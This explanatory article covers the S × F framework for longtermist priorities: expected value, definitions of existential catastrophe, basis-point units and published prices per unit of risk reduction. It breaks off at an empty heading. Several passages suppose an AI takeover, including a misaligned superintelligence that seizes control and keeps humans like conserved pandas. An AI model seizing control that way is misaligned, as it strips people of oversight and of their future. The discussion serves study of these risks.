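# Splitting AI's stakes into the chance of survival and the value of surviving futures

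## Two kinds of stakes in one future

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity's future, but it could also make that future far better. Weighing both possibilities requires estimating how likely humanity is to avoid a catastrophe from which it could never recover, and how good the future will be if it does. Both estimates concern the same future, so they belong in one calculation, and one way to combine them is to multiply them. This method took its present form in 2025, but it draws on about two decades of philosophical work on existential risk and the ethics of the far future.

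### Expected value

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes' values, weighted by probability. Suppose a farmer's orchard has a 20% chance of losing its whole crop to a late frost, a 40% chance of a poor harvest of 60 crates and a 40% chance of a good harvest of 140. The expected harvest is 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 140 = 80 crates. No actual year will produce 80 crates, but the farmer can use this average to compare purchases. Heaters that halve the chance of a killing frost, and leave the two harvest sizes equally likely, raise the expected harvest to 90 crates. Fertiliser that doesn't protect against frost but makes any surviving crop a fifth larger raises it to 96. If the two cost the same and the farmer can afford only one, the fertiliser is the better purchase, even if frost is the greater worry.

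The same arithmetic applies to the future of civilisation, but a known difficulty is that a tiny probability of an enormous outcome can dominate the average. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) relax most of their simplifying assumptions, but they concede that a controversial one about very small probabilities may be essential to their argument.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

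An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys nearly all of the future's potential value. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to cause either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

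Extinction is one of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk. In the second, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, by which he means productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. This could happen through a collapse with no recovery or a stable global regime that blocked further change. In the third, humanity reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. In the fourth, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them.

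Human extinction is therefore not necessary for an existential catastrophe, and MacAskill and Assadi add in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that it is not sufficient either. In their example of a catastrophe that people survive, a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs) takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps *Homo sapiens* in existence much as people conserve giant pandas. The species could also disappear while something worthwhile carried on. Bostrom uses "humanity" for all Earth-originating intelligent life, which includes descendants who had changed too much to count as *Homo sapiens*. Another intelligent species might also evolve after human extinction, though Bostrom thinks this far from certain and sees no guarantee that such a species would have the qualities people value.

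### Why the far future dominates judgments about AI

Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second would prevent the rest of human history.

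Bostrom calculates that if Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it has room for about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill cite scenarios that range from 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, if civilisation stays on Earth about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, to 10<sup>45</sup>, if digital minds spread across the Milky Way. Nobody can say confidently which is closest to the truth, but Greaves and MacAskill point out that the average tends to depend mostly on the largest scenario a person gives any credence. Halving the probability of the modest scenarios therefore changes the average little. A reader who distrusts small credences in huge outcomes has much more reason to doubt that average.

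Longtermism is the view that people should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. Greaves and MacAskill defend a stronger version, which holds that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. Someone who holds this view can still care how AI affects medicine or employment over the next twenty years, but they will expect those effects to be small compared with any that last for millions of years.

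AI could plausibly have effects of that kind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. MacAskill and Assadi describe its arrival as a likely moment of lock-in, when some distribution of power, set of values or form of government becomes effectively permanent. People might give control to AI systems, or lose it to them without consenting. Lasting decisions could also follow about whether to create a permanent world government, what legal rights digital beings have, and who may settle space or use its resources.

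People describe the stakes of AI both as the threat of a vast loss (everything a catastrophe would destroy) and as the chance of a vast gain (improving a future that might otherwise be mediocre). Adding separate estimates of the two can count the same value twice. In the orchard, a crop that escapes the frost averages 100 crates without fertiliser and 120 with it. If an adviser says that frost threatens 120 crates, since the orchard could yield that many, and then adds 20 for the benefit of fertiliser, the adviser has counted those 20 crates twice. Likewise, anyone who values the loss from an AI catastrophe at the full potential of the future has already included the gain from reaching that potential.

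### From Maxipok to two factors

Because the future could be so large, Bostrom proposed a rule he called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, reasoning that altruism is scarce and should go where it achieves most. A person who follows Maxipok strictly considers only the chance of avoiding catastrophe and ignores how good the future would be after that. This omission matters little if nearly all the futures that avoid catastrophe are about equally good.

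MacAskill and Assadi describe a hypothetical case in which following Maxipok loses a good deal of value. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to zero, but cultural and moral diversity shrinks, authoritarian control grows, and the future is 5% worse at every later time. Suppose that surviving without these harms is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. The expected value of the future is then 95 if governments unite and 99 if they don't. Under Maxipok, they should still unite, because a 5% loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe, however long it lasts.

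The numbers are hypothetical, and Bostrom could reply that any rule of thumb fails somewhere. But the case does count against treating the rule as a complete guide, as plenty of people seem to do. *Against Maxipok*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, says a popular view among longtermists is that improving the long-term future amounts to reducing existential risk.

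The philosopher Nick Beckstead had raised the underlying objection in his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He accepts that the far future matters overwhelmingly but denies that Maxipok follows. An existential risk of 1% takes 1% off the expected value of the future, so anything else that makes the whole future 1% better does as much good as removing that risk. Beckstead calls a lasting shift in the path of civilisation a trajectory change, and his examples include the framing of the US Constitution and the rise of Christianity. Preventing an existential catastrophe is the extreme case. Smaller changes in values or social norms might make the future better by a hundredth, a thousandth or a millionth. Each would achieve less than averting a catastrophe but might be much easier to bring about.

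These smaller changes might not last. Later generations, richer and better informed, could presumably repair most of the faults they inherit. Beckstead accepts this as a general presumption but names two exceptions: people whose values have shifted may not see a fault as a fault, and an entrenched standard may take more effort to replace than the replacement is worth. He also acknowledges that the effects are hard to foresee. Nobody could have predicted the long-run influence of Jesus's life, so he expects the best methods to be broad ones, such as better education or political institutions. In a later online comment, Beckstead recommended thinking about AI in terms of long-term lock-in rather than global catastrophic risk. Some writers have since narrowed the term "trajectory change". *Past and future trajectory changes*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, reserves it for improvements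 made by means other than preventing existential catastrophe.

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, use an example to test definitions of existential catastrophe. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, permits no chance of escape and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last people die. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption, although most of the damage was done when the regime took power. Bostrom's definition correctly places the catastrophe at the takeover. The case is harder if the regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to prevent it. But it is odd to call it one if humanity later gets free, because then the loss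 was not permanent.

They solve this by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. The takeover counts as one immediately, whatever happens later. If the chance of escape then disappears, that is a second catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value is lost.

The same definition works in reverse. An event after which expected value is much higher is an existential eucatastrophe, a word adapted from J. R. R. Tolkien's term for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The chance of such an event is existential hope. Escape from the regime would be one example, and the origin of life was probably another. Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2024) surveys the possible definitions and tentatively suggests that the definitions based on expected value and on lost potential are equivalent in theory, once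 "potential" is given its best interpretation.

The terms "existential risk" and "existential hope" let people sort their efforts into reducing risk and raising hope, but the sorting was difficult from the start, particularly for AI. A contributor to an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* proposed that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, worked to reduce existential risk, but was also seeking to increase existential hope if it aimed to build a safe AI. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already seen why the categories overlap. Bostrom measures loss against the most optimistic potential humanity could reach, so by his measure a failure to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. They preferred to keep both terms because people think more naturally about events than about things that fail to happen. That is a good reason to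 use two terms, but it doesn't justify adding a total for risk reduced to a total for hope raised, because the two overlap.

MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell put the two concerns into a single model in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (August 2025). The expected value of the future is approximately the product of two factors, which they call Surviving (S) and Flourishing (F). S is the probability that nothing this century locks in a future of near-zero value. F is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids catastrophe, expressed as a share of the best feasible future, an outcome so good that there is only a one in ten thousand chance of anything better. For illustration, they set S at 80% and F at 10%, so a future without catastrophe would on average achieve only a tenth of the value of the best feasible one. The implied 20% risk is at the top of the 10–20%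 range that Bostrom called fairly typical in 2013, when he warned that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment.

Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, usually compare problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance, which Forethought calls scale, is the total value at stake, and the split into S and F is a way of measuring it. Neglectedness is how little money and labour a problem already receives; the less it receives, the more an extra contribution tends to achieve. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve. MacAskill and Trammell guess that raising F is 10 to 100 times more neglected than raising S, because most people want to stay alive and will pay for safety once they recognise a danger, while very few care how anyone uses resources outside the solar system. They also guess that raising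 F is 10 to 100 times less tractable, because a single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for AI safety research, whereas rules for digital rights or space settlement need governments to agree. The two guesses roughly cancel, so the comparison depends on importance. MacAskill and Trammell trust their tractability guess least, and say that if the case for working on F fails, low tractability is probably the reason.

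## Deriving the product step by step

A shorter calculation also gives the orchard's expected harvest of 80 crates. The chance of escaping the frost is 80% and the average crop without frost is 100 crates, so the expected harvest is 0.8 × 100 = 80. This works because a killing frost leaves nothing to pick. If the frosted trees still produced 5 crates, the full calculation would be 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 5 = 81, and the shorter one would miss one crate. S × F applies the same shortcut to the future, and much of its derivation consists of making the non-survival term small enough to drop.

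### What the scale measures

MacAskill and Trammell define value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. They divide an action's expected value into the parts that arise before and after 2100, and work only with the later part. Adding the two parts assumes that value is roughly separable over time, meaning that the value of what happens in one period doesn't depend on what happened in another. Ignoring the earlier part assumes longtermism. If the later part is vastly larger, the best action overall must also be close to the best for the period after 2100.

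The extinction of all life that originated on Earth has a value of 0 on their scale, and the best feasible future has a value of 1, or 100%. Human extinction doesn't automatically score 0, because MacAskill and Trammell think another species would more likely than not eventually develop a civilisation if only *Homo sapiens* died out. They are more confident of this than Bostrom is. A pandemic that killed every person but spared other animals would leave a good chance of "survival" in their sense, so S is not the same as the chance that people are still alive in 2100.

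Gambles give the numbers between 0 and 1 their meaning. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill compare futures this way in an essay in *Better Futures* (2025), the series that MacAskill and Trammell's paper supplements. They call one future more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the second. By the same method, a future is worth 10% if a guarantee of it is as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

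This is the standard construction of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, but Moorhouse and MacAskill apply it to what is impartially better and not to what one person prefers. It requires four conditions:

- **Completeness:** any two prospects are comparable.
- **Transitivity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
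- **Independence:** mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison doesn't change which side is better.

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a reasonable moral view might break these conditions. On such a view, for example, two very different civilisations might not be equally good even though neither is better. Someone who holds such a view may have no single number to use for F.

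Equal steps on this scale matter equally, so moving from a 50% future to a 60% future matters as much as moving from 0% to 10%, as MacAskill says in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), a post introducing the series. The scale also makes a low F a stronger claim than it first appears. An F of 10% implies that surviving this century, with all the uncertainty about what follows, is only as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. A reader who thinks this gamble is clearly worse than surviving should use a higher F. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that such comparisons can be counterintuitive, and add that a person can think a gamble has the better expected outcome and still think it wrong to take that risk on other people's behalf.

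### From the total to the product

The derivation starts from the law of total expectation, the rule that gives the orchard's 81 crates. If V is the value of the future after 2100 and the vertical bar means "given", then:

E[V] = S × E[V | survival] + (1 − S) × E[V | no survival]

Suppose at first that "no survival" means that something has happened by 2100 to lock in a future worth exactly 0. The second term is then zero, which leaves:

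E[V] = S × E[V | survival]

A civilisation that survives this century may still perish in a later one. Let q be the chance that it also survives the later centuries, by which MacAskill and Trammell mean a very long period such as the next billion years. They don't require it to last forever, which is probably impossible. Let F be the expected value given survival in both periods, and let L be the expected value if civilisation survives this century but not the later period. Then:

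E[V] = S × q × F + S × (1 − q) × L

MacAskill and Trammell drop the L term because, on the longtermist view, almost all expected value lies in the distant future, which a civilisation that ends early never reaches. This argument is convincing for a civilisation that ends in the year 3000 but weaker for one that ends after 600 million years, so the approximation also depends on later catastrophes tending to come early in the billion years.

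What remains is S × q × F. MacAskill and Trammell assume that q is the same for every action under comparison, and divide by it:

E[V] / q ≈ S × F

Dividing by q is legitimate because scaling every expected value by the same positive number does not change how the actions rank. Suppose q is 50%, and two actions would bring S × F to 8.1% and 8.8%. Including q reduces these figures to 4.05% and 4.4%, but the second action is still better by the same proportion. Dividing by q does change the absolute figures. If S is 80% and F is 10%, the expected value is 8% of the value of the best feasible future before any discount for later risk, and 4% after the discount if q is 50%.

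Adding the same amount to every value also preserves the ranking, but the expected value then no longer equals the chance of survival times the average value of surviving futures. If we add 50 percentage points to every value, extinction scores 50% and the average surviving future scores 60%. The expected value becomes 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%, which is the old 8% plus 50 points, but the product is only 0.8 × 60% = 48%. We can therefore choose any unit of value, but the product equals the expected value only if catastrophe is assigned a value of zero.

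A commenter on MacAskill's post objected that getting through one century isn't enough, because longtermists want a lasting reduction in risk. MacAskill replied that a high risk in later centuries lowers the value of raising S and of raising F equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. This is right as long as q stays fixed. He and Trammell concede that people can probably affect q to some extent, but they hold it constant to keep the argument simple.

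### Why catastrophe covers a band around zero

Defining catastrophe as a future with a value of exactly zero is too strict. Few people think an AI takeover would leave a future worth nothing, so under this definition a takeover would count as survival with a very low value. MacAskill and Trammell point out that nearly all current longtermist work would then arguably be work on F, and the split would no longer separate the two kinds of effort it was meant to compare.

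They therefore widen the category, so that civilisation fails to survive if something happens this century that essentially guarantees a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A future at the top of that band is as good as a one in a thousand chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. They think this is close to what people mean in practice by existential catastrophe.

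The test concerns what is guaranteed by 2100. A civilisation that is then heading for a worthless future but could still change course has survived, and its poor prospects lower F. The word "essentially" also has to be read strictly. If a regime locks in a worthless future except for a 2% chance of escape to a future of average quality, worth 10%, the expected value is 0.2%, which is already outside the band.

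Any threshold separates some cases that are nearly alike. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that some AI takeovers and human coups count as failures to survive while others count as reductions in F, and that this can be unintuitive. The choice of threshold affects S and F much more than it affects their product. Suppose the running example's 80% chance of survival includes a 5% chance of a future worth 0.11%, just above the band. Reclassifying that future as a catastrophe lowers S to 75% and raises F to about 10.7%, but the product is still 7.99%. Two people with identical beliefs about the future can therefore report different values of S and F if they draw the line in different places.

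### Why the top of the scale is a centile

The best feasible future is the one at the 99.99th centile of a person's probability distribution over how good the future will be. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe it as what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well. They avoid the word "utopia" because it suggests perfection.

A centile ties the unit to what a person thinks could actually happen. The best imaginable future would make a poor unit. It might be physically impossible, or there might be no best one, since for any good future a person can perhaps imagine another twice as large. Every realistic future would be worth almost nothing by that standard.

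By definition, there is a one in ten thousand chance of a future better than the "best feasible" one, so it is not an upper limit. MacAskill and Trammell treat 100% as the ceiling on F when they compare the two factors, but the definition alone doesn't rule out a higher average. If the futures beyond the centile were on average a thousand times as good as the best feasible one, they would add 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points, to the expected value, which is more than the whole 8% in the running example. A ceiling of 100% is reasonable only for someone who thinks such extreme outcomes are impossible or too improbable to contribute much.

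The unit also varies from person to person. Someone who believes humanity could never settle other star systems will put the 100% mark at a much smaller future than someone who expects humanity to fill the galaxy. The first person may then report a higher F while expecting a less valuable future. The estimate of S also affects the mark, because the distribution includes catastrophes. At S = 80%, one future in 10,000 is one in 8,000 of those in which civilisation survives. At S = 1%, it is one in 100, a far less demanding standard.

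For this reason, MacAskill and Trammell keep the original best feasible future as the unit when they ask how an action or new evidence changes F. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1,000 units and the average surviving future 100, so F is 10%. New evidence then shows that the best feasible future is worth only 500 and the average surviving future 80. Dividing by the new value of 500 would raise F to 16%, although the future now looks worse. Dividing by the original 1,000 lowers F to 8%.

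### The product as a rectangle

The product is the area of a rectangle inside a square whose sides both run from 0 to 100%. The square's area represents the best feasible future, achieved with certainty. The rectangle starts at the square's lower left corner, with S as its width and F as its height. In the running example, it is 80% wide and 10% high, so it covers 8% of the square.

The empty part of the square has three pieces. The strip to the right of the rectangle is 20% wide and 10% high, so it covers 2% of the square. Removing all risk of catastrophe without changing F would fill it. The strip above the rectangle is 80% wide and 90% high, so it covers 72%, and raising F to 100% without changing the risk would fill it. The upper right corner covers the remaining 18% and fills only if both S and F improve. *Beyond Existential Risk* contains a similar diagram, in which areas represent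 expected value relative to a guaranteed catastrophe.

*Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the areas as multiples. It estimates that if the risk of catastrophe is 20%, work on survival can multiply the current expected value by at most 1.2 (the exact figure is 100 / 80 = 1.25), while work on F might multiply it by 5 or 5,000. But if F starts at 10%, the rectangle can only become ten times as high before it reaches the top of the square. A factor of 5,000 requires F to start at 0.02% or less.

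### What the product assumes

The formula S × F rests on the following assumptions:

- Value comes in quantities that satisfy the four conditions on gambles, and expected value is the right way to compare actions.
- Value is roughly separable between past centuries, this century and later ones. Some views with an upper limit on total value reject this. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that on such views the best action today can depend on how good ancient societies were.
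- Value after 2100 matters so much more than value before it that the earlier part can't change which actions are near the best.
- A catastrophe this century leaves a future worth approximately zero, and no action under comparison makes an important difference to that value.
- A civilisation that survives this century but perishes later also produces approximately zero value.
- The chance of surviving later centuries is the same for every action under comparison.
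- The best feasible future stays fixed as the unit.

MacAskill and Trammell also assume that F is positive. The multiplication would still work if F were negative, but then a higher chance of survival would make the expected future worse.

F is already the average value of the futures in which civilisation survives, so the product is correct even if S and F are not independent, however strongly safety and quality are correlated. The correlation matters when an estimate of the benefit of raising S assumes that F will stay the same, because the futures saved from catastrophe may be worse than the average surviving future.

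The product treats Z, the expected value given catastrophe, as zero, so it omits (1 − S) × Z. By definition, Z is within about 0.1 percentage points of zero, so the omission is tiny when survival is likely but can be as large as the product itself when survival is very unlikely.

| S | F | S × F | Largest omission (percentage points) | Omission as a share of S × F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.99% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
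| 80% | 10% | 8% | 0.02 | 0.25% |
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 0.08 | 4% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.099 | 99% |

The last row matters because *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* applies the same product to a 99% risk of extinction. If every catastrophe in that case is extinction, Z is 0 and the product holds. But if some are takeovers that leave a little value, the omitted term may be nearly as large as the product.

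The error is larger if someone keeps the formula but uses a looser definition of catastrophe. Suppose the 20% risk in the running example consists of AI takeovers that leave a future worth 5%. The true expected value is 8% + 0.2 × 5% = 9%, so the product is one percentage point too low. That can be adequate for estimating the total, but the product is proportionally much further off on the benefit of prevention. Eliminating the risk would replace futures worth 5% with futures worth 10%, a gain of 0.2 × 5% = 1 percentage point, while the product implies a gain of 2.

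### The same identity in risk analysis

Risk analysts use a product of this form to calculate expected losses. If a house has a 1 in 500 chance of a fire this year and the average fire does £100,000 of damage, the expected loss from fire is £200. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give the general rule that expected loss equals the probability of an event multiplied by the average loss given that event, provided there is no loss without it. If the owner may also have to pay for burst pipes, the expected cost of those has to be added.

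S × F follows the same rule, with survival as the event and value in place of loss. Just as the fire calculation requires that nothing is lost without a fire, S × F requires that the future has no value without survival, which the band around zero makes approximately true. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the rule does not supply an agreed value for humanity's future, so someone still has to decide which consequences count and how much. In S × F, the gambles provide the scale, with the best feasible future as its unit, but each person must still judge where a given future falls on it.

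The running example can also be calculated as losses relative to the best feasible future. A catastrophe loses all of that future's value, so a 20% risk produces an expected loss of 20 percentage points. The futures that avoid catastrophe fall 90% short on average, which adds 0.8 × 90% = 72 points. The total expected loss is 92 points, or 100 minus the expected value of 8. An analyst who counted only catastrophe as a loss would include just 20 of those 92 points.

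## A common unit: basis points of future value

Few projects could plausibly recover even one of those 92 points, so people who compare projects usually work in basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. The term comes from finance, where a bank that raises an interest rate from 4% to 4.25% has raised it by 25 basis points. Both parties to a loan know what the interest rate is a percentage of. In discussions of the long-term future this is less clear, because "a basis point" can mean any of these:

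- A basis point of survival is 0.01 percentage points of S, such as a rise from 80% to 80.01%.
- A basis point of future value is 0.01% of the value of the best feasible future, which marks 100% on the value scale.
- A basis point of current expected value is 0.01% of what the future is worth in expectation today.

### Converting between the three

The running example's expected value of 8% is 800 basis points of future value. If S rises by one basis point to 80.01%, the expected value rises to 8.001%. The gain is only 0.1 basis points of future value, because the average surviving future is worth a tenth of the best feasible one. As a share of the current 8%, the gain is 1.25 basis points.

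If F rises by one basis point instead, from 10% to 10.01%, the product rises to 8.008%. The gain is 0.8 basis points of future value, because the improvement only matters in the 80% of cases where civilisation survives. That is 10 basis points of the current 8%.

| Change | Basis points of future value | Basis points of current expected value |
|---|---|---|
| S rises by one basis point | F, here 0.1 | 1 / S, here 1.25 |
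| F rises by one basis point | S, here 0.8 | 1 / F, here 10 |

In both columns, a basis point of F is worth eight times as much as a basis point of S. Forethought gets the same ratio using whole percentage points, where a point of F adds 0.008 to the product and a point of S adds 0.001. The two columns always rank actions in the same order because each figure in the right column is 12.5 times the one to its left. An action that raises both factors also produces a small joint gain, which neither row includes.

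The conversion is only as accurate as the estimates of S and F. MacAskill and Trammell's range of reasonable values runs from S = 65% and F = 50% to S = 99% and F = 1%. A basis point of S is worth half a basis point of future value at the first end of that range and a hundredth of one at the second.

A basis point of S also differs from a basis point of extinction risk, because a permanent, worthless dictatorship counts as a failure to survive under the definition of S. In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, MacAskill objects that the term "existential risk" blurs the distinction between making the future last longer and making it better on average.

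### Pricing survival

In November 2021 Linch Zhang, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, asked Effective Altruism Forum users how many dollars they would trade for a 0.01% (one basis point) reduction in the chance of existential catastrophe. A funder who has set a price can rule out some projects quickly. For example, Toby Ord estimates the existential risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, which is a hundredth of a basis point. At $100 million per basis point, even a project that eliminated that risk would be worth no more than $1 million.

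A later forum post, *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, uses a smaller unit. A microdoom is a one in a million chance of existential catastrophe, so there are 100 microdooms in a basis point of survival. The post estimates how many microdooms one person's career in AI safety averts, assuming that existential risk from AI is above 20%:

- If expanding the field from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, and everyone added contributed equally, each extra career would avert about 10 microdooms.
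- If a field of 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 points, with diminishing returns, the next career would avert 49.
- If the existing 350 people already cut the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect, the median career averts 31 and the average career 286.

The average of 286 is 10 percentage points divided by 350 people. The other results depend just as heavily on a guess about what the whole field achieves, and the post includes no measurements to support those guesses.

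The post also values a microdoom at $40 million, because a millionth of the world's 8 billion people is 8,000 people and the most cost-effective health charities save a life for about $5,000. A basis point is 100 microdooms, so it is worth $4 billion, even if we give no weight to future generations.

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Sempere, 2026) collects several other prices. Some are answers to Zhang's question, including Zhang's own, one from a forum user called Khorton and an early one from Sempere. Another comes from Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy, whom Wiblin and Harris interviewed in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021). Cotra's figure was $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point.

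| Estimate | Price per basis point of survival | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2021 | $20 billion | Doing better than spending on global health |
| Zhang, November 2021 | $100 million to $1 billion | Intuition about the available grants |
| Khorton, in reply to Zhang | $3.5 billion | Lives of people alive now |
| Sempere, in reply to Zhang | More than $70 billion | Standards from near-term charity |
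| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* | $4 billion | Lives of people alive now |

Sempere also cites a model from Rethink Priorities in which $8 billion to $20 billion buys a 0.6% reduction in existential risk. If that means 0.6 percentage points, the cost is about $133 million to $333 million per basis point. Sempere's post gives $1.6 million to $4 million, which is an arithmetic error.

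The highest price in the table is 700 times the lowest, but much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Sempere separates the value of the lives at stake, the price at which a donor should switch to global health, and the price at which a donor can buy a reduction in risk. He compares this to good headphones, which might be worth $6,000 or more to someone who works better with them, though nobody should pay that when an excellent pair costs less than $500. Cotra's $20 billion concerns the choice between existential risk and global health. A donor can accept that figure and still turn down a project at $1 billion per basis point because others are cheaper.

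Sempere proposes three thresholds for choosing among projects that reduce existential risk. The most demanding is based on the idea that spending all the money available for reducing existential risk would be worthwhile if it removed the risk entirely. Sempere put the money at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7% to 30%, which gives an average of about $5.4 million per basis point. Under this threshold, any project that costs less deserves enthusiastic funding. For the laxest threshold, Sempere imagines a project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and takes the risk from 100% to zero. This comes to about $3 billion per basis point, and Sempere would reject anything more expensive as grossly inefficient.

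A benchmark based on technical AI safety research falls between them. Sempere assumed that the AI safety community had reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, and divided the cost of its work by that reduction. The result ranges from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of $27 million. The average cost is $94 billion, because dividing by a risk reduction that might be close to zero produces a few enormous values. But the average yield is 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or about $7.4 million per basis point. A donor who wants to increase the expected chance of survival as much as possible should use the average yield.

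Sempere posted these thresholds in July 2026 but wrote them a few years earlier for the charity evaluator SoGive, so the estimate of available money is old. SoGive suspected that the AI safety community was smaller than Sempere assumed and had reduced risk by more. Zhang warned in September 2022 that the 2021 figures were off the cuff and that too much later work might rely on them. Thomas Kwa, for example, derived prices for a range of activities by working backwards from Zhang's answer, so agreement between their estimates is not independent evidence.

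These prices can also be stated per basis point of future value. In the running example, a basis point of survival adds only a tenth of a basis point of future value, so $5.4 million per basis point of survival is $54 million per basis point of future value. A funder willing to pay that much should also be willing to pay up to $43 million for a basis point of F.

### Improvements that survival units miss

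Suppose a reform raises F from 10% to 11% and leaves S at 80%. The expected value rises from 8% to 8.8%, a gain of 80 basis points of future value. To do as much good by reducing risk, a project would have to raise S from 80% to 88%, which is 800 basis points of survival, or 80,000 microdooms. But the reform averts no microdooms, so a funder who ranks projects by cost per microdoom would not choose it at any price.

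Measuring actions in units of survival can also make harmful ones look beneficial. In MacAskill and Assadi's bioterrorism example, a world government raises the chance of survival by 100 basis points but lowers the expected value of the future.

A broader definition of existential risk helps only a little. Zhang defined it as the risk of an outcome that permanently keeps the future below 50% of the value it could have had. This counts some losses of quality as well as extinction, but it still sorts every outcome into one of two categories. Under this definition, replacing a future worth 49% with one worth 51% averts an existential catastrophe, whereas replacing a future worth 10% with one worth 49% averts nothing. The definition of S also has a threshold, but F measures the differences in value among the futures above it.

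One reply to Zhang's question proposed a unit close to a basis point of future value: a ten-thousandth of the difference between a catastrophic future and a near-optimal one. People could then use it to compare work on risk with work that improves the future in other ways.

The units are easy to confuse. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* equates a microdoom with a millionth of the entire future, or about 300,000 star systems if humanity's descendants settle only the Milky Way. In the running example, averting a microdoom gains a millionth of the value of the average surviving future, but only a ten-millionth of the value of the best feasible one. A reader who takes "the entire future" to mean a galaxy put to its best use would overstate the gain tenfold.

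### Absolute and proportional gains

How many basis points of survival a project gains depends partly on risks it doesn't address. Suppose a project removes a 1% chance of a pandemic that would end civilisation. If there is no other risk, S rises from 99% to 100%, a gain of 100 basis points. Now suppose civilisation also faces a later, independent risk from AI, with a 99% chance of destroying it. Without the project, the chance of surviving both is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.99%. With the project it is 1%, so the same project gains one basis point.

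| Other risk | S before | S after | Gain in basis points of survival | Proportional gain in S | Proportional cut in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 100 | 1.01% | 100% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 50% | 50 | 1.01% | 0.99% |
| 99% | 0.99% | 1% | 1 | 1.01% | 0.01% |

At a price of $100 million per basis point, the project is worth $10 billion in the top row and $100 million in the bottom one. The absolute figures correctly measure how much good the project does. If AI will almost certainly destroy civilisation in the following decade, preventing a pandemic saves very little of the long-term future. But two people who agree completely about pandemics may report gains that differ a hundredfold because they disagree about AI.

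They would agree on the proportional gain, which is the same in every row. If F doesn't change, expected value rises by the same proportion, about 101 basis points of its current level. For one person choosing among projects that affect only the long-term future, absolute and proportional gains give the same ranking, because every project starts from the same value. The two measures can give different answers when the alternative lies outside the product, such as help for people alive now. A 1.01% rise in a very small expected value may then be worth less than the alternative, and only the absolute figure shows this. For example, doubling S from one in a million to two in a million is a 100% proportional gain but adds only a hundredth of a basis point of survival.

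The result also depends on the two risks being independent. If the pandemic and the AI catastrophe could never both happen, their probabilities would add up to 100%. Removing the pandemic would then raise S from zero to 1%, a gain of 100 basis points.

The last column of the table gives the proportional cut in risk. Writers don't always make clear whether they mean a proportional or an absolute cut. If the risk starts at 20%, as in the running example, "a 10% reduction" could mean a fall to 18% or to 10%. The first adds 200 basis points to the chance of survival, and the second adds 1,000. The microdoom post avoids this ambiguity by specifying that its reductions are absolute.

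### Log odds and "dignity"

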